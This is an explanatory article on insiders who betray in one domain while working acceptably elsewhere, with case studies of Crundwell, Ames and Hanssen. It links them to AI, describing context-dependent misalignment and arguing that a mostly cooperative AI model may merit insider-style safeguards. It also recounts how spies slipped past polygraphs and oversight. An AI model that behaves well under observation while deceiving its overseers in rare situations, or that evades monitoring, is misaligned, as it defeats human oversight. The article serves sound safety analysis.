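# Trusted insiders who betray in one domain while performing loyally elsewhere

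## Trusted insiders and betrayal confined to one part of the job

An insider is someone an organisation has given access to things it values, such as money, secrets or computer systems. Most insiders never abuse that access. Among those who do, some of the most damaging kept their jobs for decades and did most of their work acceptably while stealing or spying in one part of it. Their cases used to interest mainly security officers and auditors, but researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now also cite them as a reason for caution about AI systems that behave well most of the time.

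Rita Crundwell was comptroller of Dixon, a small city in Illinois, from at least May 1983. In December 1990, the regional news outlet Shaw Local (2013) reported, she opened a bank account under the name Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account. Over the next 21 years she moved nearly $54 million of city money through it, partly by using more than 179 false invoices that showed the city paying the state's transport department. She took more than $44 million of this in her last ten years in office, an average of over fifty times her $83,400 salary each year. She kept running the city's finances throughout. The theft came to light when a coworker discovered the account, according to NBC Chicago's *Ex-Dixon Comptroller Gets 19.5 Years in $53 Million Scam*. President Biden commuted her sentence in December 2024, which angered many in Dixon, according to Shaw Local's *From arrest to commutation*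 (2024).

Crundwell was able to keep Dixon's books and steal from the city for two decades partly because she had sole oversight of its money, so nobody else had to look closely at her fake invoices, which lacked the emblem that real ones carried. Dixon's residents also trusted her. But the theft also affected her ordinary work. A teaching case, the University of New Mexico's *Dixon Fraud*, includes the complaint of the city's street superintendent, who could not resurface roads or replace vehicles because Crundwell constantly told him that there was not enough money. She must have seemed careful to him, but the theft had spread into the budget, and she was lying to colleagues about it as part of her normal work. Every such case raises the question of how loyal the person really was in the rest of the job.

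### Who counts as an insider

Governments have differed over whether "insider" is a neutral word or an accusation. In the United States it is neutral. The standard wording is in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), a collection that includes President Obama's 2011 executive order creating the task force and the White House policy of November 2012. The collection defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a US government resource, including information, equipment, buildings and other staff. Insider threat is the danger that such a person "will use her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm" to national security, so an official who exposes a secret by mistake falls under the same heading as a spy. The task force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) still builds on the 2012 policy.

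In a fact sheet, the National Insider Threat Task Force describes the threat as coming from someone who "misuses or betrays, wittingly or unwittingly" his or her access. A person can misuse access without knowing it, but it is much harder to see how someone could betray anybody without knowing it.

Until May 2023, NPSA, Britain's national authority for personnel security, defined an insider as a person who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. Under that definition, Crundwell's honest colleagues would not have been insiders. NPSA now uses the word for anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, so even a retired employee counts. In British usage, "insider threat" now means the people who intend to cause harm or are likely to, while in American usage it means the danger they pose. NPSA explained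 that people often cause harm without intending to, and that most definitions in the research literature are based on access and do not require malice. It also thought that the old wording had failed to distinguish the whole workforce from the few dangerous people in it.

Paul Martin, a former head of NPSA's predecessor, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute stay close to the older sense of "insider" rather than adopting NPSA's new wording. They point out that the new wording makes everyone an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people who work on AI, reserves the term for a person who "betrays trust" through conduct that could do harm. Martin and Mercer add that the definition works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity".

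Their definition fits Crundwell exactly, but nobody could have applied it to her in 2005, when the city still thought she was an honest official. A security office has to decide whom to watch before it knows who has betrayed it, so the wider sense works better. In that sense, an insider is a person or system that an organisation has given legitimate access to things it values, and insider threat is the danger that the insider will use that access to do harm. Some writers call this danger "insider risk". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for the task force's definition of insider threat. The paper is a policy memorandum written largely at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

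### Domain-limited betrayal and its neighbours

Insider threat is therefore a very broad category that includes the spy, the clerk who loses a memory stick and the employee who attacks a colleague. Crundwell belongs to a much narrower category, domain-limited betrayal, in which an insider confines deliberate harm to one part of the work, or to one kind of opportunity, while doing the rest acceptably. The kind of opportunity need not match a department or a duty. For example, an official might handle every file properly except those about one foreign country.

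Four other sorts of insider are easy to confuse with this one.

An infiltrator already means to serve another party when he joins. DW reported that the US Justice Department described the case of Victor Manuel Rocha, an American diplomat who spied for Cuba from at least 1981, as one of the "longest-lasting infiltrations" of the US government. To colleagues, an infiltrator's career may look identical to that of an employee who turned halfway through, but the infiltrator does good work to keep his position, never out of loyalty. Infiltration is the less common pattern. Martin and Mercer write that most known insiders who did harm turned to it after they had joined.

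Careless employees do harm without meaning to. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, separates negligence, where people know the rules and ignore them, from accidents, such as mistyping an address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. Senior officials can also pose a non-malicious risk. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) gives the example of CISA's acting director, who uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception to the rules.

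An openly disgruntled employee does mean harm, but others can see the grievance. According to CISA, many such people want to "get even" over a missed promotion, a lack of recognition or a dismissal, and they may sabotage equipment or harass colleagues. Their open resentment gives managers a warning, though managers may fail to act on it. By contrast, a resentful employee who hides the grievance and keeps working well may well be a domain-limited betrayer.

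Leakers who think they are loyal to a higher cause are the hardest to classify. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, sent classified reports and diplomatic cables to online outlets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* criticises the 2012 policy for putting very different acts into one category and so letting spy-hunters pursue people suspected of leaking. Obama's order does keep insider threat programmes away from disclosures that the whistleblower statutes protect, but that protection depends on the law rather than the leaker's conscience. Pistillo and colleagues similarly read the common definitions as counting harm even if the insider believes the act is righteous.

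Publicity separates leakers from spies better than sincerity does, because a spy can also claim good intentions. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, spied for Cuba for nearly a third of a century. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Analyst sentenced for spying for Cuba*, he said that he meant his own country no harm and wanted only to help Cuba's people, and the judge answered that he had betrayed America. A leaker to the press wants the disclosure known, even if he hides his own part in it, and his employer soon learns that something has gone wrong. Myers could keep spying only as long as the State Department didn't know, and in that respect he resembles Crundwell more than he resembles Manning.

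### Performance, loyalty and trust

Saying that someone "did good work" while betraying an employer describes their performance, which is how well they do the assigned work. Loyalty is acting for the organisation's interests even when disloyalty would benefit them and would probably go unnoticed. A slow and muddled clerk who reports an overpayment that nobody else would have noticed is loyal, despite performing badly. A fraud investigator who sells one suspect his own file is disloyal, even if the investigator performs well by closing every case on time.

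Employers see much more of an employee's performance than of their loyalty. On most working days nothing would reward a betrayal, so an honest day's work by a loyal employee and by a disloyal one can look the same. Martin and Mercer adopt a widely used model in which a trustworthy person has benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. Daily work shows competence and a good deal of consistency, but benign intentions are much harder to see in it. Martin and Mercer also list competence among the things that increase an insider's capacity to do damage.

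They also distinguish trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good behaviour from somebody else. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities in the trusted person that would justify that trust. Crundwell had been untrustworthy since at least 1990, but Dixon trusted her until a coworker came across the account. Someone can also be trustworthy without yet being trusted. A new cashier who would never steal may have to wait a year for the key to the safe.

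### From employees to AI models

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The best-known kind, the large language model, learns from text and produces text. An AI agent is a model that someone has given tools, such as a web browser, a company's email account or the power to run code, and that takes a series of actions towards a goal. This matters for security because an agent can, for example, delete files itself, whereas a model that only answers questions can do little unless a human acts on its answers. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Misalignment that occurs in some kinds of situation but not others is called context-dependent misalignment, and it is the closest machine counterpart to domain-limited betrayal.

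Organisations already give AI systems the kind of access that makes a person an insider. Pistillo and colleagues point to AI models on the US military's classified networks and to GenAI.mil, a military AI platform with more than 1.3 million users. Official guidance has been slower to treat AI systems as insiders. Most of the definitions the memorandum reviews still refer to "a person". CISA revised its main guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026. The new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA updates insider threat guide*), but not AI systems as possible insiders.

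The human cases enter the debate about AI through an argument with four premises, the last of which is also its practical upshot:

1. Good conduct in most domains of a job is compatible with betrayal in one.
2. Ordinary observation samples mostly the harmless domains.
3. The harm can lie in the rare domain.
4. So a mostly cooperative AI model may deserve the safeguards that an organisation applies to a trusted insider.

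None of these premises is an accusation against any particular model. Premise 1 is only that the combination is possible, so one well-documented case is enough to establish it. Premise 2 concerns the observer. A supervisor who reads a random sample of someone's work will read mostly routine work, because most work is routine, and the same is true of a company that judges a model by thousands of everyday requests. Premise 3 is that the damage need not be proportional to the time spent causing it, since a spy can do it in an afternoon. The word "may" in premise 4 leaves open how strong safeguards such as access limits, monitoring and repeated testing should be, and what they should cost.

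Martin and Mercer come close to the middle of this argument when they warn that people may over-trust a language model that is nearly always right, and so believe one very damaging falsehood. Pistillo and colleagues reach a conclusion like premise 4 more directly, arguing from access and capability without needing the claim that good behaviour elsewhere proves little.

The evidence is uneven, and Martin and Mercer call the research base on insider risk "flimsy" for humans and AI alike. Official inquiries into single spies, such as Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI, can show in detail what a betrayer's other work was like, but not how common the pattern is. Databases of convicted spies can help estimate frequency, but only among those the authorities caught. Studies by CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, extend the question beyond espionage to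 employee sabotage, theft and fraud. Interviews with offenders can reveal how they explained the double life to themselves, though people practised in deception may not be reliable witnesses. Research on screening bears on premise 2 because it can measure how much a clean record or a passed test should reassure an employer. None of these sources can establish that an AI model would behave as a person does. That requires experiments that put models in an insider's position, where researchers can repeat a situation and change one detail at a time, and observations of models in real use, which can show whether the behaviour occurs outside staged tests.

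## Aldrich Ames at the CIA, 1985–1994

Aldrich Ames, a US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) officer, sold secrets to Moscow from the spring of 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. His spying led to the execution of ten people who had been secretly informing the CIA and the FBI about the Soviet Union. He had worked at the CIA for more than twenty years before he began spying, and his managers kept giving him posts with access to secrets for almost nine years afterward.

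Most public information about Ames's career comes from two inquiries. The CIA Inspector General, Frederick Hitz, led a team of twelve and published an unclassified abstract of its findings. The team interviewed over 300 people and gathered 45,000 pages of documents, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). The Senate committee relied heavily on Hitz's report, so where the two agree, they are often drawing on the same interviews. But the committee also held closed hearings and read the FBI's debriefings of Ames, and its chairman, Dennis DeConcini, questioned him in jail in August 1994. Both inquiries depend on Ames's own account of what he was thinking, which he gave after pleading guilty and promising to cooperate.

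### An uneven career before the spying

Ames joined the CIA's records staff full time in 1962 and trained five years later as an operations officer. Operations officers recruit and manage sources, the people who secretly give information to an intelligence service. A psychological assessment before the training put him at the low end for this work because he seemed to be a loner, but his instructors later rated him "strong".

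Ames's first foreign posting, to Ankara from 1969 to 1972, started well, but by the third year his superiors thought him unsuited to field work, and he considered resigning. He then did well for four years at headquarters. In New York, from 1976 to 1981, he handled two important Soviet sources, and his supervisors rated him "superior" or the equivalent in four years out of five. Early in 1982 he ranked in the top 10% of his grade, and that May he received his last promotion. In Mexico City, from 1981 to 1983, he found few new sources, filed his accounts late and often got little done after long lunches at which he drank.

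According to Hitz, Ames was good at analysis, writing and managing sources others had recruited, but bad at recruiting new ones. His results therefore depended largely on what a post required. His later tour in Rome, when he was already spying for the Soviet Union, went wrong in much the same way as his tour in Mexico City. A manager who compared the two would have found little to suggest that he had changed sides in between.

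In September 1983 a former supervisor from New York brought Ames into the division that ran operations against the Soviet Union. He became chief of a counterintelligence branch, which checked whether the CIA's Soviet sources were genuine and whether the Soviets had discovered them. The job let him look into every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers. Two measures of his ability as an employee gave different results. His appraisal called his performance "excellent", but the CIA Inspector General found that he came out very near the bottom quarter when the CIA compared him with other operations officers of his grade. His direct supervisors tended to be generous, and even in Mexico City they marked his performance as "good".

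### April to June 1985

Ames separated from his first wife in October 1983. He agreed to pay her $12,600 in instalments and to take on $33,350 of debts. Rosario Casas moved in with him that December, and his borrowing grew. She was a Colombian diplomat whom the CIA had used as a paid source in Mexico City. Ames later told DeConcini that his position had not been truly desperate and that he could have worked his way out of it.

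Ames's job gave him the opportunity to spy for the Soviets, because he could telephone their embassy or walk into it without having to explain himself. Since 1984, with his superiors' approval, he had been meeting embassy officials under a false name to judge whether any of them might become a source.

On 16 April 1985, Ames went to the Soviet embassy to see Sergey Chuvakhin, a diplomat who worked on arms control. He gave the duty officer an envelope for the embassy's senior officer from the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service. It contained details of two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA, a page from an internal CIA directory with Ames's own name highlighted, and a request for $50,000. Ames considered the information almost worthless because the CIA believed that the KGB had sent these people itself, so he would be selling the KGB the names of its own agents.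 He later called the plan a "scam". His offer made him a volunteer, a spy who offers his services to a foreign power without being approached.

On 15 May a KGB officer at the embassy passed Ames a note accepting the price, and two days later Chuvakhin gave him the cash. Ames said he thought he was finished at that point.

On 13 June he met Chuvakhin again and handed over between five and seven pounds of CIA messages, which he had carried out of headquarters in plastic bags. (Ames remembered the date as 17 June.) The papers identified more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important sources. The KGB had not asked for them, and Ames did not name a price. CIA officials testified that they knew of no larger delivery of sensitive material to the KGB at a single meeting. Ames crippled the CIA's Soviet operations with this one delivery, which strongly supports the third premise of the argument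 about AI, that the harm can lie in a rare part of the work.

Ames gave several explanations for the June delivery that are hard to reconcile. In the interview that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence printed with its report, he said that after the payment he felt "the enormity of what I had done" and feared that he had crossed a line and could not go back. He described the following weeks as a kind of sleepwalking, and called the April plan rational and the June delivery irrational. He also knew by then that he could have as much money as he wanted. He mentioned safety as a "secondary motivation", because some of the people he named were KGB officers who might hear about him and warn the CIA. Hitz's abstract gives much more weight to the fear of exposure.

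Ames told FBI investigators that, looking back, he had left his first letter open-ended so that the KGB would expect more from him. But he told DeConcini that he had made it very clear that this was a one-time deal. He gave his real name in the letter, which suggests that he expected a longer relationship, although he said he did it only to make sure the KGB would respond. He may really have planned to make only one sale, or the plan may have been partly a way of making the first step feel smaller.

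Ames's motives changed. He began spying because of debts he could have paid off, but within two months he was protecting himself and looking forward to being rich. Late in 1985 the KGB told him it would pay him another $2 million. By June 1992 he was writing to his handlers that his most immediate need was money, because he had to cash in investments to cover his expenses. He knew that some of the people he had named would face the death penalty, and told Senator DeConcini that he "did not agonize over it".

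Ames also questioned debt as an explanation, saying that plenty of people with his access must have had worse money troubles and had not become spies. He said the "barriers" that stop other people had failed in his case. The CIA Inspector General lists his reasons: he had permission to meet Soviet officials, he did not expect to face a lie-detector test soon, long talks with those officials had lowered his opinion of the CIA's work, and he believed that other people's rules did not apply to him. The CIA could have changed the meetings and the timing of the test without knowing anything about his character.

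### How loyal he was in the rest of his work

On 1 August 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB colonel, defected to the United States, and the CIA made Ames one of the three officers who questioned him. Ames questioned him 20 times in August and September, sometimes alone. The CIA learned a great deal from Yurchenko, including how to identify another Soviet spy, and Ames told the KGB everything that Yurchenko was giving away. The debriefings were therefore part of both his loyal work for the CIA and his betrayal of it.

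His meetings with Chuvakhin also served two purposes. Officially, Ames was still assessing Chuvakhin as a possible source. A CIA official told the Senate committee that Ames had to make the operation look good enough to continue, but not so good that a colleague would want to take it over. In Rome, where he was posted from July 1986 to July 1989, he used another Soviet embassy official in the same way and carried documents out of the office in shopping bags. His work for the CIA there was mediocre to poor. He managed relations with US military intelligence units well, but Hitz found few other achievements.

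After Rome, the CIA brought Ames back to the Soviet division. In 1990 his superiors put him on a panel that decided promotions for mid-level operations officers, which gave him access to the personnel records of everyone in that grade. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he ranked third from the bottom among 200 officers in his own group at the time. That October he moved to the Counterintelligence Center, where he wrote papers on the KGB. To his surprise, his computer account there gave him access to double-agent cases, in which a foreign service wrongly believes it has recruited someone, and he betrayed a significant amount of what he found.

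Ames's last post, from December 1991, was in the Counternarcotics Center, where he worked on sharing intelligence about drugs with former Soviet states. This post should be the best example in his career of loyal work done alongside the spying. His supervisors there rated him a strong performer, although they knew that he sometimes slept at his desk and avoided projects that bored him. But the annual reviews ranked him in the bottom sixth of operations officers of his grade. He complained to his handlers, "My lack of access frustrates me". When a change to the computer system in late 1993 gave him more access, he began copying secret cables onto disks, and the FBI arrested him before he could deliver them. He seems to have done less harm in this post mainly because he had fewer secrets to sell.

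Ames's case therefore supports only a weak form of the first premise, that good conduct in most of a job is compatible with betrayal in one part. His work was acceptable in some posts, and supervisors praised it more than it deserved. But acceptable work is not the same as loyalty, and it is hard to find anything in the inquiries' accounts after April 1985 that he did for the CIA that required a personal sacrifice. He limited his betrayal to what Moscow would pay for, but nearly every job he held gave him something it would buy.

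### Edward Lee Howard and the wrong diagnosis

The KGB began arresting the CIA's sources within months. By the end of 1985 the Soviet division knew it had a disaster, and Edward Lee Howard was a convenient person to blame. The CIA had hired Howard in 1981 and told him about several of its sources while preparing him for a post in Moscow. It dismissed him in 1983 after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph examination. Howard was bitter and went to the KGB, probably in January 1985. He was the spy Yurchenko helped to identify, and he escaped abroad that September.

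Howard had betrayed some operations, but his betrayal could plausibly explain fewer than half of the more than 20 that the CIA lost in this period. He had known nothing, for example, about three of the CIA's most valuable sources, whose arrests it learned of that autumn and winter. The KGB encouraged the mistake by spreading the word that Howard was mainly to blame. Then, in December 1986, a US Marine guard named Clayton Lonetree confessed that he had had a relationship with the KGB while serving at the Moscow embassy. Investigators spent months on the theory that he had let the KGB in to read the CIA's files, but most had given it up by the end of August 1987. Ames had written to the KGB from Rome that the Lonetree case would draw attention away from him.

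The discovery of one spy, Howard, seems not to have made the CIA much quicker to suspect a second. A presidential advisory board that reviewed his case blamed the Soviet division's inability "to think the unthinkable", that one of its own officers could be a spy. In June 1986 the CIA's director, William Casey, wrote that he was appalled by the same attitude. Even so, the four-person task force the CIA created that October studied the lost cases without drawing up a formal list of suspects.

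The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed the culture of the operations directorate for officers' reluctance to suspect a colleague. Officers saw themselves as an elite, and anyone who had got through training, a polygraph and a foreign posting became a "member of the club" whose fitness nobody questioned again. A more respectable reason for the reluctance was the memory of James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence until 1974 and had suspected almost everyone. Because of him, the CIA had dismissed some officers without adequate justification. Many experts also assumed that the KGB would never arrest so many sources at once if it still had a spy to protect. Ames had made the same assumption, and his handlers later apologised to him for the arrests.

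In 1991 one of Ames's co-workers told a security investigator that he did not think Ames was a spy but would not be surprised if he were. When asked to explain, the co-worker took the remark back because Ames had the wrong "profile", but added that he did not trust Ames as a colleague.

In January 1986 the Soviet division sharply reduced the number of people who could see its new cases, a precaution that did not require anyone to suspect a colleague. Those cases appeared to survive. The restriction may have helped, but Ames had also left the division for language training the previous October, so it is hard to know how much. Some officials mistakenly concluded that the problem had gone away.

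### The signs that colleagues saw

Ames drank openly. One of his supervisors in Rome recalled that he was drunk about three times a week between 1986 and 1988, and after an embassy reception in 1987 he passed out in the street and woke up in a hospital. He never received an official reprimand in 31 years at the CIA. However, the CIA Inspector General pointed out that heavy drinking by itself does not predict spying, because so many people drink too much and so few become spies.

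The meetings Ames failed to report were more revealing. The FBI identified more than 14 meetings with Chuvakhin between May 1985 and July 1986, but Ames had stopped reporting them by July 1985. The FBI asked the CIA for the missing reports two or three times, then let the matter drop. In Rome, one of his subordinates searched the office database and concluded that Ames was not reporting all his contacts with a Soviet official, but did not tell a senior manager.

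Ames spent far more than he earned. In August 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Virginia. He also bought two Jaguars within three years, and in Rome the couple had telephone bills of $5,000 a month. The FBI calculated that he spent at least $1,397,300 between April 1985 and November 1993, while his take-home pay totaled $336,164. He let colleagues believe that Rosario's family in Colombia was rich, and most of them believed it.

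Colleagues saw suspicious behaviour in several of Ames's posts, but they seldom recorded it, and nobody connected the incidents. The second premise of the argument about AI, that ordinary observation samples mostly the harmless domains, therefore doesn't really explain what protected him.

### The tip, the polygraphs and the bank records

In November 1989, a CIA employee who knew Ames and his wife, Rosario, well became the first person to report that Ames was living beyond his means. The employee also knew that Rosario's family was not wealthy and that Ames had had access to the operations lost in 1985 and 1986.

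The CIA had one investigator for leads such as Ames's unexplained wealth. He found no mortgage on Ames's house, and in January 1990 the Treasury Department told him about three large cash transactions totaling about $50,000. He then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. When he returned, his superiors assigned him other leads, some of them overseas, and in August 1990 a defector's story about a different spy set off a search that lasted over a year without result. The investigator had also recently spent a year on another employee with unexplained money, whose spouse turned out to have an inheritance. This may have made an innocent explanation for Ames's wealth seem more likely. In December 1990 the investigator asked for a new background check and a polygraph. The team had chosen to wait for Ames's routine test in 1991 to avoid alarming him.

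Ames had already passed one polygraph while spying. In May 1986 he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit him. He said he worked on Soviet operations and worried that the Soviets might approach him in Rome. The examiner accepted this, repeated the questions and passed him, describing him as "bright" and "direct". FBI specialists who reviewed the charts in 1993 concluded that nobody had resolved that reaction, and also saw signs of deception on the questions about disclosing secrets.

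In April 1991 Ames reacted again during a polygraph test, this time to a question about hiding contacts with foreigners. After several hours the examiner stopped the test and called it incomplete. The examiner wrote in the file that Ames was probably not a spy, but that his money left some doubt. Security staff finished a background check the day of that session and found that he was living far beyond his salary. Four days later Ames passed with a different examiner. Neither examiner had the results of the background check, but investigators still took the pass as "a clean bill of health". That July a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Rosario's family was well off, and by the autumn the inquiry into Ames had stopped.

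Experts disagree about why the polygraphs failed to expose Ames. Several CIA polygraph examiners told Hitz's team that the charts were worthless because the examiners who tested Ames had been so friendly that he had no fear of being caught. The FBI's reading suggests that the charts did contain a warning. Ames said that he had used no drugs or special technique, and that the KGB had advised him to relax. Both times, the examiners noticed a reaction and then let him talk or wait his way past it. Passing in 1986 also made him more confident. But he said that he might not have started spying if he had known in April 1985 that he would be tested the next year, so the polygraph might have worked better as a deterrent than it did as a detector.

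In 1991 the CIA and the FBI formed a joint team, which listed everyone with access to the lost cases, something nobody had done in 1986. It found 198 people and picked out 29, including Ames. In 1992 the team obtained his bank and credit card records. That August a CIA member of the team compared the dates of his deposits with the dates of his meetings with Chuvakhin, and found that he had usually deposited large sums of cash on the business day after a meeting. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997) found that these records had been available since 1987 or 1988. It blamed the delay on the CIA, which did not share the 1989 tip with the FBI until 1991, and on the FBI, which had never pressed for a joint investigation.

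The FBI opened a full investigation in the spring of 1993. In September agents found a torn note in Ames's rubbish about a secret meeting in Bogotá, and in October they copied files at his home about his dealings with the KGB. They arrested him on 21 February 1994, shortly before he was due to travel to Moscow on CIA business. Hitz concluded that catching him had taken so long because the CIA had made too little effort, "not because he was careful and crafty".

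Ames pleaded guilty that April and received a life sentence. He told the court that he had acted "for the basest motives", but also that spying was a "sideshow" and that he had not noticeably damaged the United States, according to the Associated Press' *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets* (2026). He died on 5 January 2026, aged 84, in the federal prison at Cumberland, Maryland, according to HSToday's *Aldrich Ames, CIA's Most Damaging Spy, Dies at 84 in Federal Prison* (2026).

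## Robert Hanssen at the FBI, 1979–2001

After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI spent years looking in the CIA for another of Moscow's spies, who had reportedly done even more damage. The spy was Robert Hanssen, a supervisor at the FBI itself. Hanssen first sold secrets to Soviet intelligence in November 1979 and continued, with long breaks, until the FBI arrested him on 18 February 2001, two months before he had to retire.

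The fullest public account of Hanssen's career is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Its ten investigators collected more than 368,000 pages from five government bodies, held over 200 interviews and questioned Hanssen at length. The full 674-page report is Top Secret, and the 31-page public summary gives the inspectors' conclusions but little of the testimony behind them. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs, led by William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, drew on four more conversations with Hanssen for *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). Hanssen had pleaded guilty in July 2001 under a deal that required him to cooperate. Much of what is known about his reasons comes from his own statements, which the inspectors did not always believe.

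### Three periods of spying

Hanssen had been an accountant and a Chicago policeman before he joined the FBI in January 1976. Two years later he moved to its New York office. While still working on criminal cases there, he spent hours in an unmonitored file room reading about Soviet espionage, and worked out who some of the FBI's best Soviet sources were. In November 1979, eight months after his transfer to counterintelligence, he took a package to an officer of the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, during working hours. Like Ames, he volunteered. The GRU paid him at least $21,000 over the next year and a half. The information he gave in return included the identity of Top Hat, a GRU officer who had long been an FBI source. Webster's commission reported that he named Top Hat because he feared the man might be a threat to him, much as Ames later named KGB officers who might have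 heard about him.

This first period ended in the spring of 1981, after his wife, Bonnie, found him reading a message from the GRU in their basement. He played down what he had done. He says he then confessed to a priest, who told him he did not have to turn himself in and suggested giving the money to charity. He broke off contact with the GRU and, by his own account, made several $1,000 donations. In the commission's shorter version, he stopped when he moved to Washington and told his wife about it, which makes the decision sound more voluntary.

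In October 1985, just over a week after starting a new job in New York, Hanssen wrote to the KGB. He asked for $100,000, received $50,000, and named three Soviet officers working for the United States, whom Ames had also betrayed. The Soviets executed two and sentenced the third to fifteen years' hard labour. Over the next six years Hanssen handed over thousands of pages, including American plans for nuclear war, and the KGB paid him at least $500,000 and three diamonds. The inspectors thought his motives were much the same as in 1979, but by now he also knew he had spied once without being caught, and his latest post in Washington had given him far more valuable secrets to sell.

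Hanssen stopped spying again after collecting $12,000 in December 1991. He said that growing guilt and confession to priests had led him to stop. The inspectors were sceptical. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and Hanssen knew that the FBI and the CIA had begun a new joint search for spies. Both events made it more likely that somebody would expose him.

Hanssen broke his silence in July 1993, when he went up to a man from the GRU in the garage of the block where the man lived. He said he was an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB and held out a package about FBI double agents working against the GRU, but the officer refused it. Russia protested to the US government, apparently thinking the FBI had staged the approach. The FBI opened an investigation, which Hanssen followed on the bureau's own computers. He told the inspectors that he wanted to know why the GRU was still using double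 agents he had already exposed, and that he "felt pity" for the GRU. He denied needing money, but he had asked his mother for $10,000 on the day of the approach. His father had died the day before, which Hanssen claimed not to remember.

By the spring of 1999 Hanssen owed money on credit cards, cars and school fees. His mother had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s but had since told him she was running out of money. At about this time he found documents in the FBI's case database about its search for a Russian spy, and within a day he knew the name of the suspect, a CIA officer who was innocent; the spy was Hanssen himself. He later said that he went back to the Russians partly to warn them and so "save" the CIA officer, although it is hard to see how warning Moscow would have helped him. Hanssen also wanted about $100,000 to steady his finances until he retired. The Russians left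 him $50,000 that August.

### The years without spying

The FBI arrested Hanssen a little over 21 years after he first approached the GRU, but his three periods of spying covered only about nine of those years. The *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants* (Pluta, 2001), sworn by an FBI agent, lists two long stretches within those periods, from November 1985 to June 1986 and from August 1986 to August 1987, when the spy was inactive and Hanssen was working in New York.

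If investigators had followed Hanssen in 1983 or 1996, they would probably have seen no packages or payments, because he had no contact with Moscow in those years. The FBI reinvestigated his background only once, in 1996, in the middle of his longest break from spying. Investigators could still have found old evidence then, such as his bank deposits. His computer use could also have exposed him. In July 1997, two years before he returned to spying, he searched the FBI's case database for his own surname. In 1998 he searched for his home address and for "dead drop", a hidden place where a spy and his handlers leave packages for each other.

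The gaps in Hanssen's spying are weak evidence of loyalty, although he still had secrets that Moscow would have bought. He stopped in 1981 because his wife had caught him, and in 1991 probably because the risk had grown. He never told the FBI what he had already given away. During the first gap he worked in the Soviet Analytical Unit, which gave him access to the FBI's most sensitive Soviet sources, and he learned there much of what he sold after October 1985. In March 2000, when the Russians had been silent for months, he wrote to them that he was "insanely loyal", although he had left them without a word for most of the 1990s.

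### How reliable he was in the rest of his work

Hanssen seemed to his colleagues an unlikely spy for Moscow. He had six children, went to Mass every day, was active in the conservative Catholic organisation Opus Dei and spoke against communism. He had no trouble with drink or gambling and, unlike Ames, did not show off his money. He hid cash at home in a gym bag that sometimes held up to $100,000. He spent the KGB's money on private schools and an addition to the house, but also on a stripper. He bought her a Mercedes and took her along on an FBI inspection trip to Hong Kong.

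Some of his work was useful. Early in his career he designed a system for prioritising cases, and the FBI was still using it in 2003. He managed the New York office's counterintelligence database and built a system for uploading and searching internal memoranda. Several early supervisors thought him smart and analytical, and his evaluations were generally average to favourable. His work also later helped him spy. According to Webster's commission, he used a system he had set up in an earlier job to prepare the material on double agents that he took to the garage in 1993.

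The inspectors thought him "a mediocre agent" in most other respects. He received very favourable evaluations in the Soviet Analytical Unit between 1987 and 1990 but produced little there. He told the inspectors that he found the post "overwhelmingly attractive" because it let him see so much. From 1992 he ran an economic espionage unit, where he often sat in his office for hours listening to foreign-language tapes, and field offices complained that he turned down too many of their proposals. The FBI suspended him for five days after a physical altercation with a female employee.

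The FBI removed him from that unit in April 1994, and the next year it sent him to the State Department as a liaison officer. According to Pluta's affidavit, he headed an interagency counterintelligence group there. The inspectors found that the job took no more than a few hours a day and that nobody supervised him. Nobody wrote a performance evaluation of him in six years. He watched films on his laptop, visited friends and searched the FBI's database.

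Hanssen also mishandled secrets in ways unrelated to his spying for Moscow. He told people in other divisions and agencies about Soviet sources they had no need to know about. He gave sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing, and he told British intelligence about an investigation after FBI managers had decided not to. After the incident with the defector, colleagues informally tried to keep the most sensitive material from him. One of them reported the incident to a supervisor, who took no formal action.

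"Reliable elsewhere" describes Hanssen poorly. He was good with computers and adequate in undemanding jobs, but he was careless with classified information for most of his career, including years when he was not spying. His betrayal was confined more clearly to certain periods than to certain subjects. His case supports the first premise of the argument about AI, that someone can behave well in most of a job while betraying in one part of it, but only if a favourable evaluation counts as good conduct. Those evaluations mostly measured performance, and the colleagues who worked closely with him knew they could not trust him with secrets.

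### Why the checks failed

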